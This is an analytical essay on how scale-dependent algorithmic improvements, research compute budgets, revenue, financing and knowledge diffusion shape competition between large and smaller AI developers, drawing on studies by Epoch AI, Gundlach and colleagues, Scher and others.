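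Gundlach and colleagues considered three more improvements that they couldn't test well at this size. Drawing on other studies, they estimated gains of up to 3-fold from better training text, about 1.7-fold from better ways of cutting text into tokens, and about 2-fold from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of the model's parameters for each token. Even with these included, the total was less than 100-fold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

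### Where the rest may have come from

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a scaling law to each family. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The gap widens because the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, with an exponent of 0.093 compared with 0.067 for the LSTM. The 2017-style transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so the later improvements they tested hardly changed it.

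Both exponents are well below the 0.154 that Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla experiments imply, probably because the training text and tokens differed. They are useful for comparing the two families within this experiment, but they can't be used directly in calculations based on Chinchilla.

The second change that depends on scale is in how developers divide their compute. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most additional compute into bigger models and relatively little into more training text. Chinchilla later showed that model size and the amount of text should grow together. The older advice wastes little compute at the scales where Kaplan and colleagues tested it, but the waste grows with the budget. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for this waste, which gives a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, 3.4 at 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. They assume that developers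 followed the advice, which they can't confirm for many models.

Finally, they extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the size of a notable training run in 2023 on the trend they used. The total gain over LSTMs has three parts:

- 352 times from replacing LSTMs with 2017-style transformers
- 3.7 times from dividing compute as Chinchilla did
- 2.6 times from everything else they included, mostly mixture-of-experts designs

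The product of these gains, before rounding, is 3,360. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues assign credit in proportion to the logarithm of each gain, which attributes 88 percent of the total to the two changes that depend on scale. For a model trained on only 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain would be about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to ten years of better hardware.

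The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budget is roughly 100,000 times that of the biggest runs, so small errors in the exponents change the total greatly. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25 percent smaller or larger, and the curves still passed through the measured values at 10¹⁶ operations, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that the dependence on scale might change at larger scales. Researchers have spent years learning how to train larger and larger transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little similar work on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might fall behind more slowly.

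I therefore put little weight on the number 3,360. The finding that transformers improve relative to LSTMs as compute grows is better supported, because it appears within the measured range. The two changes that depend on scale still account for most of the progress across the range of totals above.

### Who gains from a method that everyone has

When developers share a method, a tenfold advantage in compute stays the same if the method's gain is constant, but matters more if the gain grows with scale. The measured exponents can be used to estimate roughly how much more.

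Suppose that one developer has ten times as much compute as another. When both use LSTMs, the larger developer has 14 percent less reducible loss. When both switch to transformers, it has 19 percent less. To get a lead of that size with LSTMs, it would have needed about 24 times its rival's compute:

10^(0.093 / 0.067) ≈ 24

Moving the LSTM's exponent a quarter of the way toward the transformer's would make the result about 18, and moving it the same distance away would make it about 34. In both cases the smaller developer has a better model than before and knows everything the larger one knows, but is further behind. Gundlach and colleagues likewise think that over the past decade developers with large budgets got far more out of new algorithms than small ones did.

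This widening happens only once, however. After both developers have switched, they are on the same curve, and a steady tenfold advantage is still worth 19 percent. Transformers made scale more valuable than it had been, but they don't by themselves make a lead keep growing. The lead would keep growing only if the larger developer increased its compute advantage or somebody kept discovering methods with steeper curves.

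Other algorithms may well save more as compute grows, too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that mixture-of-experts designs do, although Gundlach and colleagues counted them as a constant twofold gain. It cites one study that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The estimates differ widely, but the gain increases with scale in both studies.

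Some improvements, by contrast, help small developers proportionally more than large ones. Forethought also cites research on data filtering, the removal of low-quality text before training. Filtering helped when compute was scarce, but its benefit shrank as compute grew, until not filtering at all worked best.

Much of what people call algorithmic progress may be progress in data. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) made that argument, and Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) tested it. Patel and Han took a public training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared the results on fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data cut the required compute by a factor of 12.0, while six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of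 3.7.

Multiplying those two factors would give 44, but moving from the 2019 recipe and text to those of 2025 gave a gain of only about 15 times over the period, or 1.57 times a year. As in the transformer experiments, a developer gains less from making all the changes together than the separate gains suggest.

Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models. A small model has little capacity, so bad text crowds out good text, whereas a large one can absorb almost anything useful. A developer with a huge budget can also run out of selected text and have to train on the same passages dozens of times, which works worse than using more text of lower average quality. But their largest runs used only about 1/600,000 of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5, and they didn't test text written by other models, so the experiment is weak evidence about the value of better data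 to a leading developer.

They also warn against dismissing improvements in training recipes. Many of these stop large training runs from failing or running out of memory, so their main benefit is to let a developer use more compute. Experiments that measure savings at small scale show almost none of this benefit, although a developer with many chips may need these improvements.

### Disagreement about the yearly rate

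The measured rate of algorithmic progress can depend on which older method is used as the baseline. Suppose developers invent nothing and simply train larger mixture-of-experts transformers every year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the gain over LSTMs would rise by about 63 percent a year, because the gap between the two architectures widens with compute. Measured against ordinary transformers, yearly progress would be zero if the gain over them is a constant factor of two, as they assume.

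How much algorithms appear to contribute also depends on the chosen level of performance. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easy target makes new algorithms look unimportant, because old ones can reach it with somewhat more compute. With a hard target, old algorithms may need an almost unlimited amount of compute, so new ones appear to explain nearly all of the improvement.

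Even without these complications, the data are poor. The 2024 estimate of about 3 times a year has a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 64, according to a later analysis by Epoch AI. The estimate also assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given date. This is false, and the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that it can badly distort the result. If the developers with the most compute also tend to have the best methods, it is hard to separate the effects of the two on model performance. The true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower.

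In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers tried to separate the two by looking at families of models. They first combined the results of 38 tests into one capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that the score depends on training compute like this:

S = k · ln F + b

- S is the capability score.
- F is the training compute.
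- k measures how much capability rises with compute.
- b measures the quality of the algorithms and data.

Within a family that uses the same methods at several sizes, b is constant, so the differences between its members reveal k. The researchers could then calculate b for other models and see how it changed. Among the best models it rose by 0.297 a year, and the average k was 0.168, which gives the yearly saving:

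e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k, which comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The first two families imply yearly savings of about 5 and 4 times, while Llama 3.1 implies 20. Extra compute seems to have raised capability less there, so the calculation attributes more of the industry's progress to algorithms. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no good reason to leave it out, and their overall range is 1 to 50 times. They also assume that the saving is the same at every scale, because they didn't have enough data to test this.

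The highest prominent estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, takes a capability level, finds the first model that reached it, and then looks for later models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. The slope of a line through these models is the rate of progress at that level. The median over all levels is a factor of 16 a year, while an average that gives more weight to the levels Scher trusts most is nearly 60. He doesn't fully trust this calculation, and his overall estimate is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

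One reader objected that the result depended on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, which both probably used far more compute than they needed. Scher removed them and still got a median of 16 and a weighted average of 44, and the reader conceded the point. Other objections are harder to answer. Developers may have trained later models to do well on popular tests, and many of those models reason at length before they answer, which shifts some of the compute from training to use.

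The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher, but it costs more to run on the same questions because it writes many more tokens for each answer.

The table shows how long a tenfold saving would take at each rate. A developer with a tenth of a leader's compute would need about that long to match the leader's current model if its own compute didn't grow.

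| Source | What it covers | Saving per year | Time for a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and text, small models | 1.57× | 5 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, reconstructed from separate inventions | 2.1× | 37 months |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 25 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | The most capable models | 6× | 15 months |
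| Epoch AI's informal guess | All training | 10× | 12 months |
| Scher | Reaching an old level cheaply | 16–60× | 7–10 months |

In practice, the smaller developer's compute also grows. If it grows fourfold a year, roughly the pace of OpenAI's total compute in 2024 and 2025, the wait falls to about 11 months with a threefold yearly saving and to between 5 and 7 months with Scher's rates. The leader will have advanced further by then, so these are estimates of how far behind the smaller developer is and don't imply that it ever catches up.

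### Reaching an old level and advancing the frontier

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Scher measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a result someone has already achieved. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods, without additional compute.

Catching up is easier because the follower knows that the goal is achievable and often has some idea of the method. It can also train on the output of a stronger model. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's performance with about 3 percent of its training compute. The follower saves this compute only because somebody else has trained the larger model, and the saving doesn't show how to build something better than that model with the same budget.

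The first model to reach a level may also have been unusually inefficient. Grok 3 was the first in Scher's data to pass one of his thresholds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with much less estimated compute, and the gap clearly didn't come from a tenfold improvement made that week. For the same reason, comparing two individual models can produce absurd rates of improvement. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 less than six months later with an eleventh of the estimated compute, which would imply a more than 120-fold saving per year. Part of the difference probably already existed when GPT-5 came out, since developers differ in efficiency at any given moment.

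Progress at the frontier is harder to measure because nobody has run the necessary experiment, which is to train a model as good as the best model of 2025 using only 2023 methods and measure the compute required. Researchers instead train or find smaller models that use the old methods and extrapolate the curve, which brings back all the uncertainty about exponents.

The catch-up rate is the relevant rate for a smaller developer that wants to sell last year's best capabilities at a low price. To overtake the leader, the developer needs methods that work beyond the level anyone has reached, and the leader's output helps much less there. The leader could therefore stay ahead indefinitely even with a catch-up rate of 60 times a year.

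### Reasoning training and GPT-5

In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 was better than its predecessor GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including programming and search, even though it probably used less training compute. Each earlier whole-number GPT model had used around 100 times as much as the one before. If nearly all savings came from a few methods that need more and more compute, capability should have stalled when training runs stopped growing.

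Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to post-training, the stage after pre-training that includes reinforcement learning. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques for training models to reason made additional post-training so effective that a developer could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance.

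Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. A developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving on pre-training is only a rough guide, because it comes from limited data and varies between tests.

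OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as big as GPT-4.5 and got an even better model, but according to Epoch AI, this would have taken too long. Reinforcement learning requires many experiments and many suitable tasks, and a bigger model makes both the experiments and the final training slower and more expensive. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming. OpenAI therefore seems to have pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result in August 2025.

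This kind of saving can't last long. It was possible because post-training used so little compute that a developer could multiply it without raising the total much. By one estimate, post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. Starting from 1 percent of pre-training compute, it would catch up in eight months, and each further increase would then take about as much compute as enlarging the whole training run. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5.

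Even with the smaller training run, OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2025 was about $9 billion, nearly twice as much as the year before.

It is unclear whether reasoning training favours large developers. Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, because otherwise it has no good attempts to reinforce. Millidge argues that it began to work partly because pre-trained models had become good enough to get some reward from the start. Forethought reports that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones, and thinks the gains probably grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured f(C) for the transformer, but nobody has published a measurement of it for reasoning training.

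The effect of a new technique on competition depends on whether it only requires a minimum model size or its benefit keeps growing with size. Reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model like GPT-2, but a medium-sized developer today trains models thousands of times larger. If there is only a minimum, such a developer is already past it and can get about the same proportional benefit as OpenAI. If the benefit keeps growing, the larger developer will get more out of the same technique once it has learned to apply it to its biggest models.

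## Why large budgets also buy better algorithms

To find out whether a method's benefit grows with model size, a developer has to try it at several sizes, and every trial uses compute. Suppose a team tests a method at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the compute planned for its final training run. The three tests together use about 11 percent as much compute as the final run, so testing nine methods this way uses about as much as the final run. Stopping at a hundredth would use a tenth as much compute per method, but the team would then have to extrapolate a hundredfold, and curves that match closely for small models can give very different predictions for large ones.

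A developer with ten times as much research compute as a competitor can test ten times as many methods at the same size, or the same number at ten times the size. Testing at a larger size matters most for scale-dependent improvements, which a team with a small budget may discard because they show no benefit in its tests. Part of an apparent algorithmic lead can therefore come from having had more compute for earlier experiments.

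### How much goes to experiments

Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' research compute went to the final training runs of released models. The last two columns follow from their figures.

| Developer | Period | Research compute | Share in final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
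| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

OpenAI spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final training runs and about 41 times as much on everything else. Compared with Z.ai, the ratios are 18 and 24. Comparing only the cost of final runs therefore understates how much more OpenAI could explore.

The OpenAI figure depends on an assumption about accounting. According to documents that investors saw in September 2024, the company would spend $3 billion on training that year and record another $1 billion for research compute, whose cost it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the total $5 billion. If OpenAI was spreading the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and final runs would account for 8 percent of it.

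Most of the $480 million is the cost of one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Middle values of 65,000 chips, 120 days and $2 give about $370 million.

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they went public, so there the uncertain part is the cost of the final runs. Denain and Wu started from the number of operations in each run and converted it into money:

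cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed, in operations per second, that it reaches in practice. Training a model with 10²⁴ operations on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, takes 1.1 million chip-hours at 25 percent utilisation and costs $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. Across the range of values that Denain and Wu consider plausible for pre-training, the same run could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. The cost of reinforcement learning is harder to estimate, since halving utilisation doubles the cost and Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5 to 20 percent in their article but 1 to 10 percent in the appendix.

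All three shares measure spending, not operations. During experiments, chips stand idle while researchers wait between runs, restart failed jobs and look for bugs, whereas engineers tune a final run to keep the hardware busy. A dollar spent on experiments therefore buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run. If it bought half as many, final runs would account for about 17.5 percent of the operations OpenAI performed for research, compared with 9.6 percent of the spending.

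### Whether followers need fewer experiments

A follower that learns from a leader's work should be able to skip many failed experiments and put more of its research compute into final runs. Denain and Wu point out that the share MiniMax puts into final runs fits this prediction, but Z.ai's doesn't.

Even MiniMax is weak support. About 40 percent of its estimated training compute went into one video model, Hailuo 02, whose estimates range from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, the same as Z.ai's, although that is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. The total may also be too low. Denain and Wu give $141 million for the four quarters to September 2025, while Epoch AI gives $142 million for just the last three, which would leave nothing for the first.

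Even with more companies, the share would be an imperfect test, because a follower that avoids a leader's mistakes may spend the savings on its own experiments. Its budget would then look just like the leader's, even though it had benefited greatly from the leader's work.

### Scarcity and abundance

People who think smaller developers innovate more usually cite DeepSeek. This Chinese company trained its V3 model on H800s, which have slower chip-to-chip connections than the H100s available to American developers. Two of DeepSeek's best-known methods save resources it had reason to conserve.

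One algorithmic improvement concerns attention, the step in which a transformer relates each token to earlier ones. When generating text, a standard transformer keeps a large set of numbers in memory for every earlier token, and in a long text these can fill the chip's memory. In 2024 DeepSeek introduced a form of attention that stores a compressed version of these numbers and reconstructs what it needs, so the same chips can handle longer texts or more users.

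The other method is for reinforcement learning. A common approach had been to train a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an attempt would score. DeepSeek dropped this network. Its model attempts each problem several times, and the software compares each score with the average of the group:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

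If one of four attempts is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the correct attempt more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

Having less compute may also lead companies to take more risks. A company that copies the leader's approach with a tenth of the leader's compute will get a worse model, so it has to try something different to get ahead. The leader may be more cautious because it has products and customers to protect.

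But DeepSeek is a single example, chosen because it succeeded. Many developers are short of chips, and most have not invented a new form of attention. Scarcity also rules out ideas that are expensive to test. A $20 million experiment would have taken 0.4 percent of OpenAI's research compute budget in 2024 and 14 percent of MiniMax's a year later. Because DeepSeek published its methods, larger developers could use them too.

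The main argument that large developers find better algorithms is that they can run more trials, but the benefit grows slowly with the number of trials. Suppose that the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and that each developer adopts the best idea it tests. The best of 10 ideas will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of 100 about 2.5. The tenfold increase in trials therefore gains about one standard deviation, which a smaller developer could make up with good enough judgement about what to test. This calculation somewhat understates the larger developer's advantage, because a larger developer can also combine several good ideas and test them at more realistic sizes.

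Large budgets also help developers hire researchers with good judgement. Anthropic spent about $2.9 billion in 2025 on staff and other non-compute costs, according to Epoch AI's breakdown. At a constant rate of spending, the comparable figures for MiniMax and Z.ai would be about $180 million and $240 million. The breakdown doesn't show individual researchers' pay, but Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts revenue per employee at roughly $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI, so both can afford very high pay. Having more chips probably helps with recruitment too, since researchers with little compute can't test many ideas. But some of the researchers these companies hire later take what they know to a rival.

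Large developers can also run more copies of their own models as research assistants. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Smaller developers may well find more improvements per dollar, but larger ones probably find more in total. Finding more per dollar isn't enough to close a tenfold gap in compute, because the smaller developer would have to keep finding improvements that the larger one neither finds nor soon learns about.

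### How a better model pays for the next one

Developers have to earn or raise the larger budgets assumed so far, and in 2026 better models brought in a great deal of money. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, report that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August. They think coding agents may have become good enough to sell widely around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

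Epoch AI's breakdown for 2025 shows how far this kind of income went at three developers. The percentages are shares of total expenses.

| | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, first three quarters | Z.ai, first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Research compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Inference compute | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
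| Staff | included in "other" | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other | $2.9 billion (30%) | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |

After paying for inference, Anthropic had $1.8 billion of revenue left, which covered 44 percent of its research compute. MiniMax's remaining revenue covered 11 percent of its research compute and Z.ai's covered 10 percent, so investors had to pay for nearly all of that compute at both companies. A year later, by Tom's Hardware's figures, Anthropic had $13.9 billion left after serving customers in the first half of 2026. That was more than twice its roughly $5.9 billion of compute for training, research and internal use.

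Lenders also finance compute before developers have the revenue to pay for it. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how others financed much of it. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt, and the chips serve as collateral.

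Broadcom, a supplier of the chips, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest protected part pays 5.75 percent interest, while the unprotected part pays 8.5 percent. On $24 billion, the difference is worth $660 million a year, though some of it arises because the unprotected lenders are also last in line for repayment. Google similarly backs another $15.2 billion of debt for five data centres.

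A medium-sized developer could in principle borrow on the same terms if a supplier guaranteed its loans, but suppliers have the most to gain from taking that risk for customers who order gigawatts of chips.

The last step is to buy chips with the money and use them to build a better model. Josh You estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. A smaller developer would have to match that growth just to keep the ratio between its budget and theirs constant.

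The loop doesn't necessarily widen the gap between developers. If two developers earn the same revenue per dollar of compute and reinvest the same share, both grow at the same rate, and a 10 to 1 ratio between them stays the same. The ratio grows only if the larger developer earns more per dollar of compute or raises money more easily. The breakdown above suggests that Anthropic does earn more than the two Chinese companies, although they also differ in age and in the markets they serve. *The finances of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined.

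Among the leaders, the developer with less compute grew faster. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI. Yet its annualised revenue reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, compared with a little over $40 billion for OpenAI in August. Part of the difference arises because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Still, the loop does not guarantee that the developer with the most chips will earn the most money.

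### Fixed costs and market concentration

Economic research from 2025 and 2026 often concludes that such a market will end up with few developers, because models are expensive to build and cheap to run. *AI and the Economy* (2026) and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) both argue this from the average cost per customer:

average cost = cost of developing the model / number of customers + cost of serving one customer

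Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion on a model, and serving a customer costs $10 a year. The first has 100 million customers and the second has 10 million. The average cost per customer is then $20 for the first and $110 for the second, so the first can charge $30 and make a profit, while the second would lose money at that price. If the second developer instead spends $100 million on its model, its average cost is also $20, and it can compete on price if customers will accept a model that cost a tenth as much to build.

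*Beyond Monoliths* (2025) cites further reasons to expect concentration, including the growing scarcity of good training data and competition for talent.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) adds a loop in which customers generate data, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more customers. The market tends towards a natural monopoly if the ratio η/μ_D exceeds a critical value, and otherwise stays competitive. η measures the strength of the loop, and μ_D can be read as the rate at which data lose their value to the company that holds them. The paper argues that human feedback and synthetic data have pushed the industry past the critical value.

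Recent history fits this poorly, since Anthropic started far behind OpenAI but overtook it in revenue. Synthetic data may also weaken the loop, because a developer can generate it without customers.

Even a few strong competitors can also greatly reduce market power. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses a textbook model of m identical companies, in which an index of market power equals 1/m. The index falls from 1 to 0.2 when a monopoly gives way to five companies, but only from 0.1 to 0.04 when ten companies become twenty-five. The paper places chips, cloud computing and access to frontier models much closer to concentrated oligopoly than to perfect competition. The five largest developers have similar amounts of compute, which fits an oligopoly better than a market in which one of them takes everything.

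### Where the loop can break

The best reply to the concentration argument is that high fixed costs may not protect the companies that pay them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that open-weight models push prices down to the cost of running a model. Any company with suitable chips can offer such a model without having paid to train it. A developer that has spent billions training a similar model must then match that price, and can't recover its training costs. The paper cites DeepSeek as proof that strong reasoning models can be built without spending as much as the largest companies do.

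Anthropic's accounts don't show this happening yet. Tom's Hardware calculates that the share of revenue left after serving customers rose from 12 percent in the first half of 2025 to 85 percent a year later. Anthropic cut the cost of typical tasks for its customers in September 2026, but it attributed this partly to greater efficiency and said it had preserved its margins. Many customers evidently did not regard cheaper models as good substitutes.

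They might do so later if Anthropic stopped improving its models. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier, and concluded that a fixed level of capability would be hard to defend in the market. A leader's high margins may therefore last only as long as it keeps paying for new models. If prices collapsed, medium-sized developers would struggle to recover their training costs too, and companies with other large sources of income, such as Google and Meta, would be best able to continue.

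Revenue can also fall behind commitments. Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months in advance, so it has to guess future demand. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* puts its total commitments at about $895 billion, against revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Only about $70 billion is due within a year, which Anthropic could pay from its $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. The reported loss is weak evidence of trouble because it includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation programme. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

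The later years are riskier. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, about one and a half times its annualised revenue in the third quarter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup the spending. OpenAI was further from covering its costs in 2025, when it had revenue of $13 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to leaked accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

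Developers that rent their chips also depend on the owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Nearly half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 were payments to Microsoft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes how Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell compute to Anthropic, resell its models and compete with it. Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, lets either side cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027. A competitor could then withdraw a large part of Anthropic's compute within a quarter.

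Finally, there may not be enough chips to buy. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Developers whose compute grows three- or fourfold a year can keep that up only by taking a rising share of the total. If the leaders used half of the world's compute and tripled their use every year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it in less than four years, or in about eighteen months if their use quadrupled every year.

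Memory and electricity are part of the difficulty. The fast memory beside the processor accounts for 63 percent of an AI chip's component cost, up from 52 percent in early 2024. Data centres need sites with large power connections, which are so scarce that Anthropic's programme relies on several builders working in parallel.

Such a shortage would slow the growth of the leaders' compute advantage, but it wouldn't necessarily help smaller developers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. A medium-sized developer looking for extra chips would have to bid against Anthropic.

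## How quickly an algorithmic lead reaches rivals

Developers can adopt each other's methods even when they can't get more chips, and the time this takes limits how large an algorithmic lead can become. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of g every year, a competitor that adopts each method d years late needs g^d times as much compute as the leader for the same result.

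If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold per year, a competitor that gets them four months late needs 1.4 times as much compute as the leader, and one that gets them seven months late needs 1.9 times as much. If the saving is tenfold per year, the factors are 2.2 and 3.8. At these rates, a smaller developer would have to stay one to two years ahead to match a rival with ten times its compute through methods alone. It would therefore need its own discoveries to reach other developers slowly while it picked up theirs quickly.

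### Publication and open weights

Once a developer publishes an idea, anyone who can implement it can use it. Z.ai's GLM-5, released in February 2026, uses a form of attention that DeepSeek had published only months earlier. With this method, the model processes only the most relevant parts of a long text.

When a developer releases a model's weights, competitors can run the model or train it further the same day. But the weights don't show them how the developer trained it or how to train its successor. *GLM-5 Scales Up* lists GLM-5's training data and method as undisclosed, although the weights are free to download.

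Much of this knowledge now flows from smaller developers to larger ones. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai release the weights of leading models and describe at least some of their methods, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to their models. Epoch AI points out that large developers follow the academic literature and can copy smaller developers, especially those with open models.

Companies also change their minds about publishing their models. Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, is available only through Meta's own service. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones closed. Baidu moved from closed to open with its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek as a reason. The gap between open and closed models therefore depends partly on which companies choose to publish their models in a given year.

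### Researchers who change employer

A researcher who moves to a competitor leaves behind the chips, code and trained model, but knows which methods worked and which plausible ones failed. Knowing about the failures may be more valuable, since MiniMax and Z.ai, like OpenAI, spend most of their research compute on experiments. The new employer still has to rebuild the method on its own systems. Epoch AI gives examples of such moves but doesn't estimate how much time they save.

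Researchers move both to and from organisations with more compute. Some have left OpenAI for Mistral, a much smaller French developer, while many others have left universities, which have very little compute, for companies that have a great deal. The larger companies pay more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, DeepSeek's pay is still only about half as much. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

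Meta hired many researchers from competitors in 2025 and already had a large supply of chips. In April 2026 its Muse Spark model scored about 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, three points below OpenAI's best model at the time. Hiring may have helped Meta catch up, but a company with a tenth of Meta's compute couldn't have caught up by hiring the same people.

### Rebuilding a rival's method

Once one developer shows that something works, others focus on reproducing it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which many runners managed soon after the first did.

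The best-documented example is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. A small team of academics built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. They knew the general outline of AlphaFold 2's design, including its use of attention, but not the exact architecture or training details, which DeepMind published on the day RoseTTAFold came out.

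RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2, by Epoch AI's estimate, but was clearly less accurate. It scored 80.3 percent on a standard measure of how closely a predicted protein shape matches the real one, while AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2 percent, so RoseTTAFold was about twice as far from a perfect score. Knowing the outline of AlphaFold 2's method saved RoseTTAFold's academic developers years of searching, but some of AlphaFold 2's accuracy came from details they didn't have.

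Reasoning models spread faster. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* dates the first really capable open one, DeepSeek-R1, to four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. It also mentions a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after the announcement. OpenAI probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it, so its real head start was longer than either interval.

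Rivals need time to train a new model as well as to understand the method. Epoch AI notes that even a competitor that understood everything on the day of release would have to train a new model, which might take three months, while the leader kept advancing. If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year, it would grow by about 40 percent in those three months.

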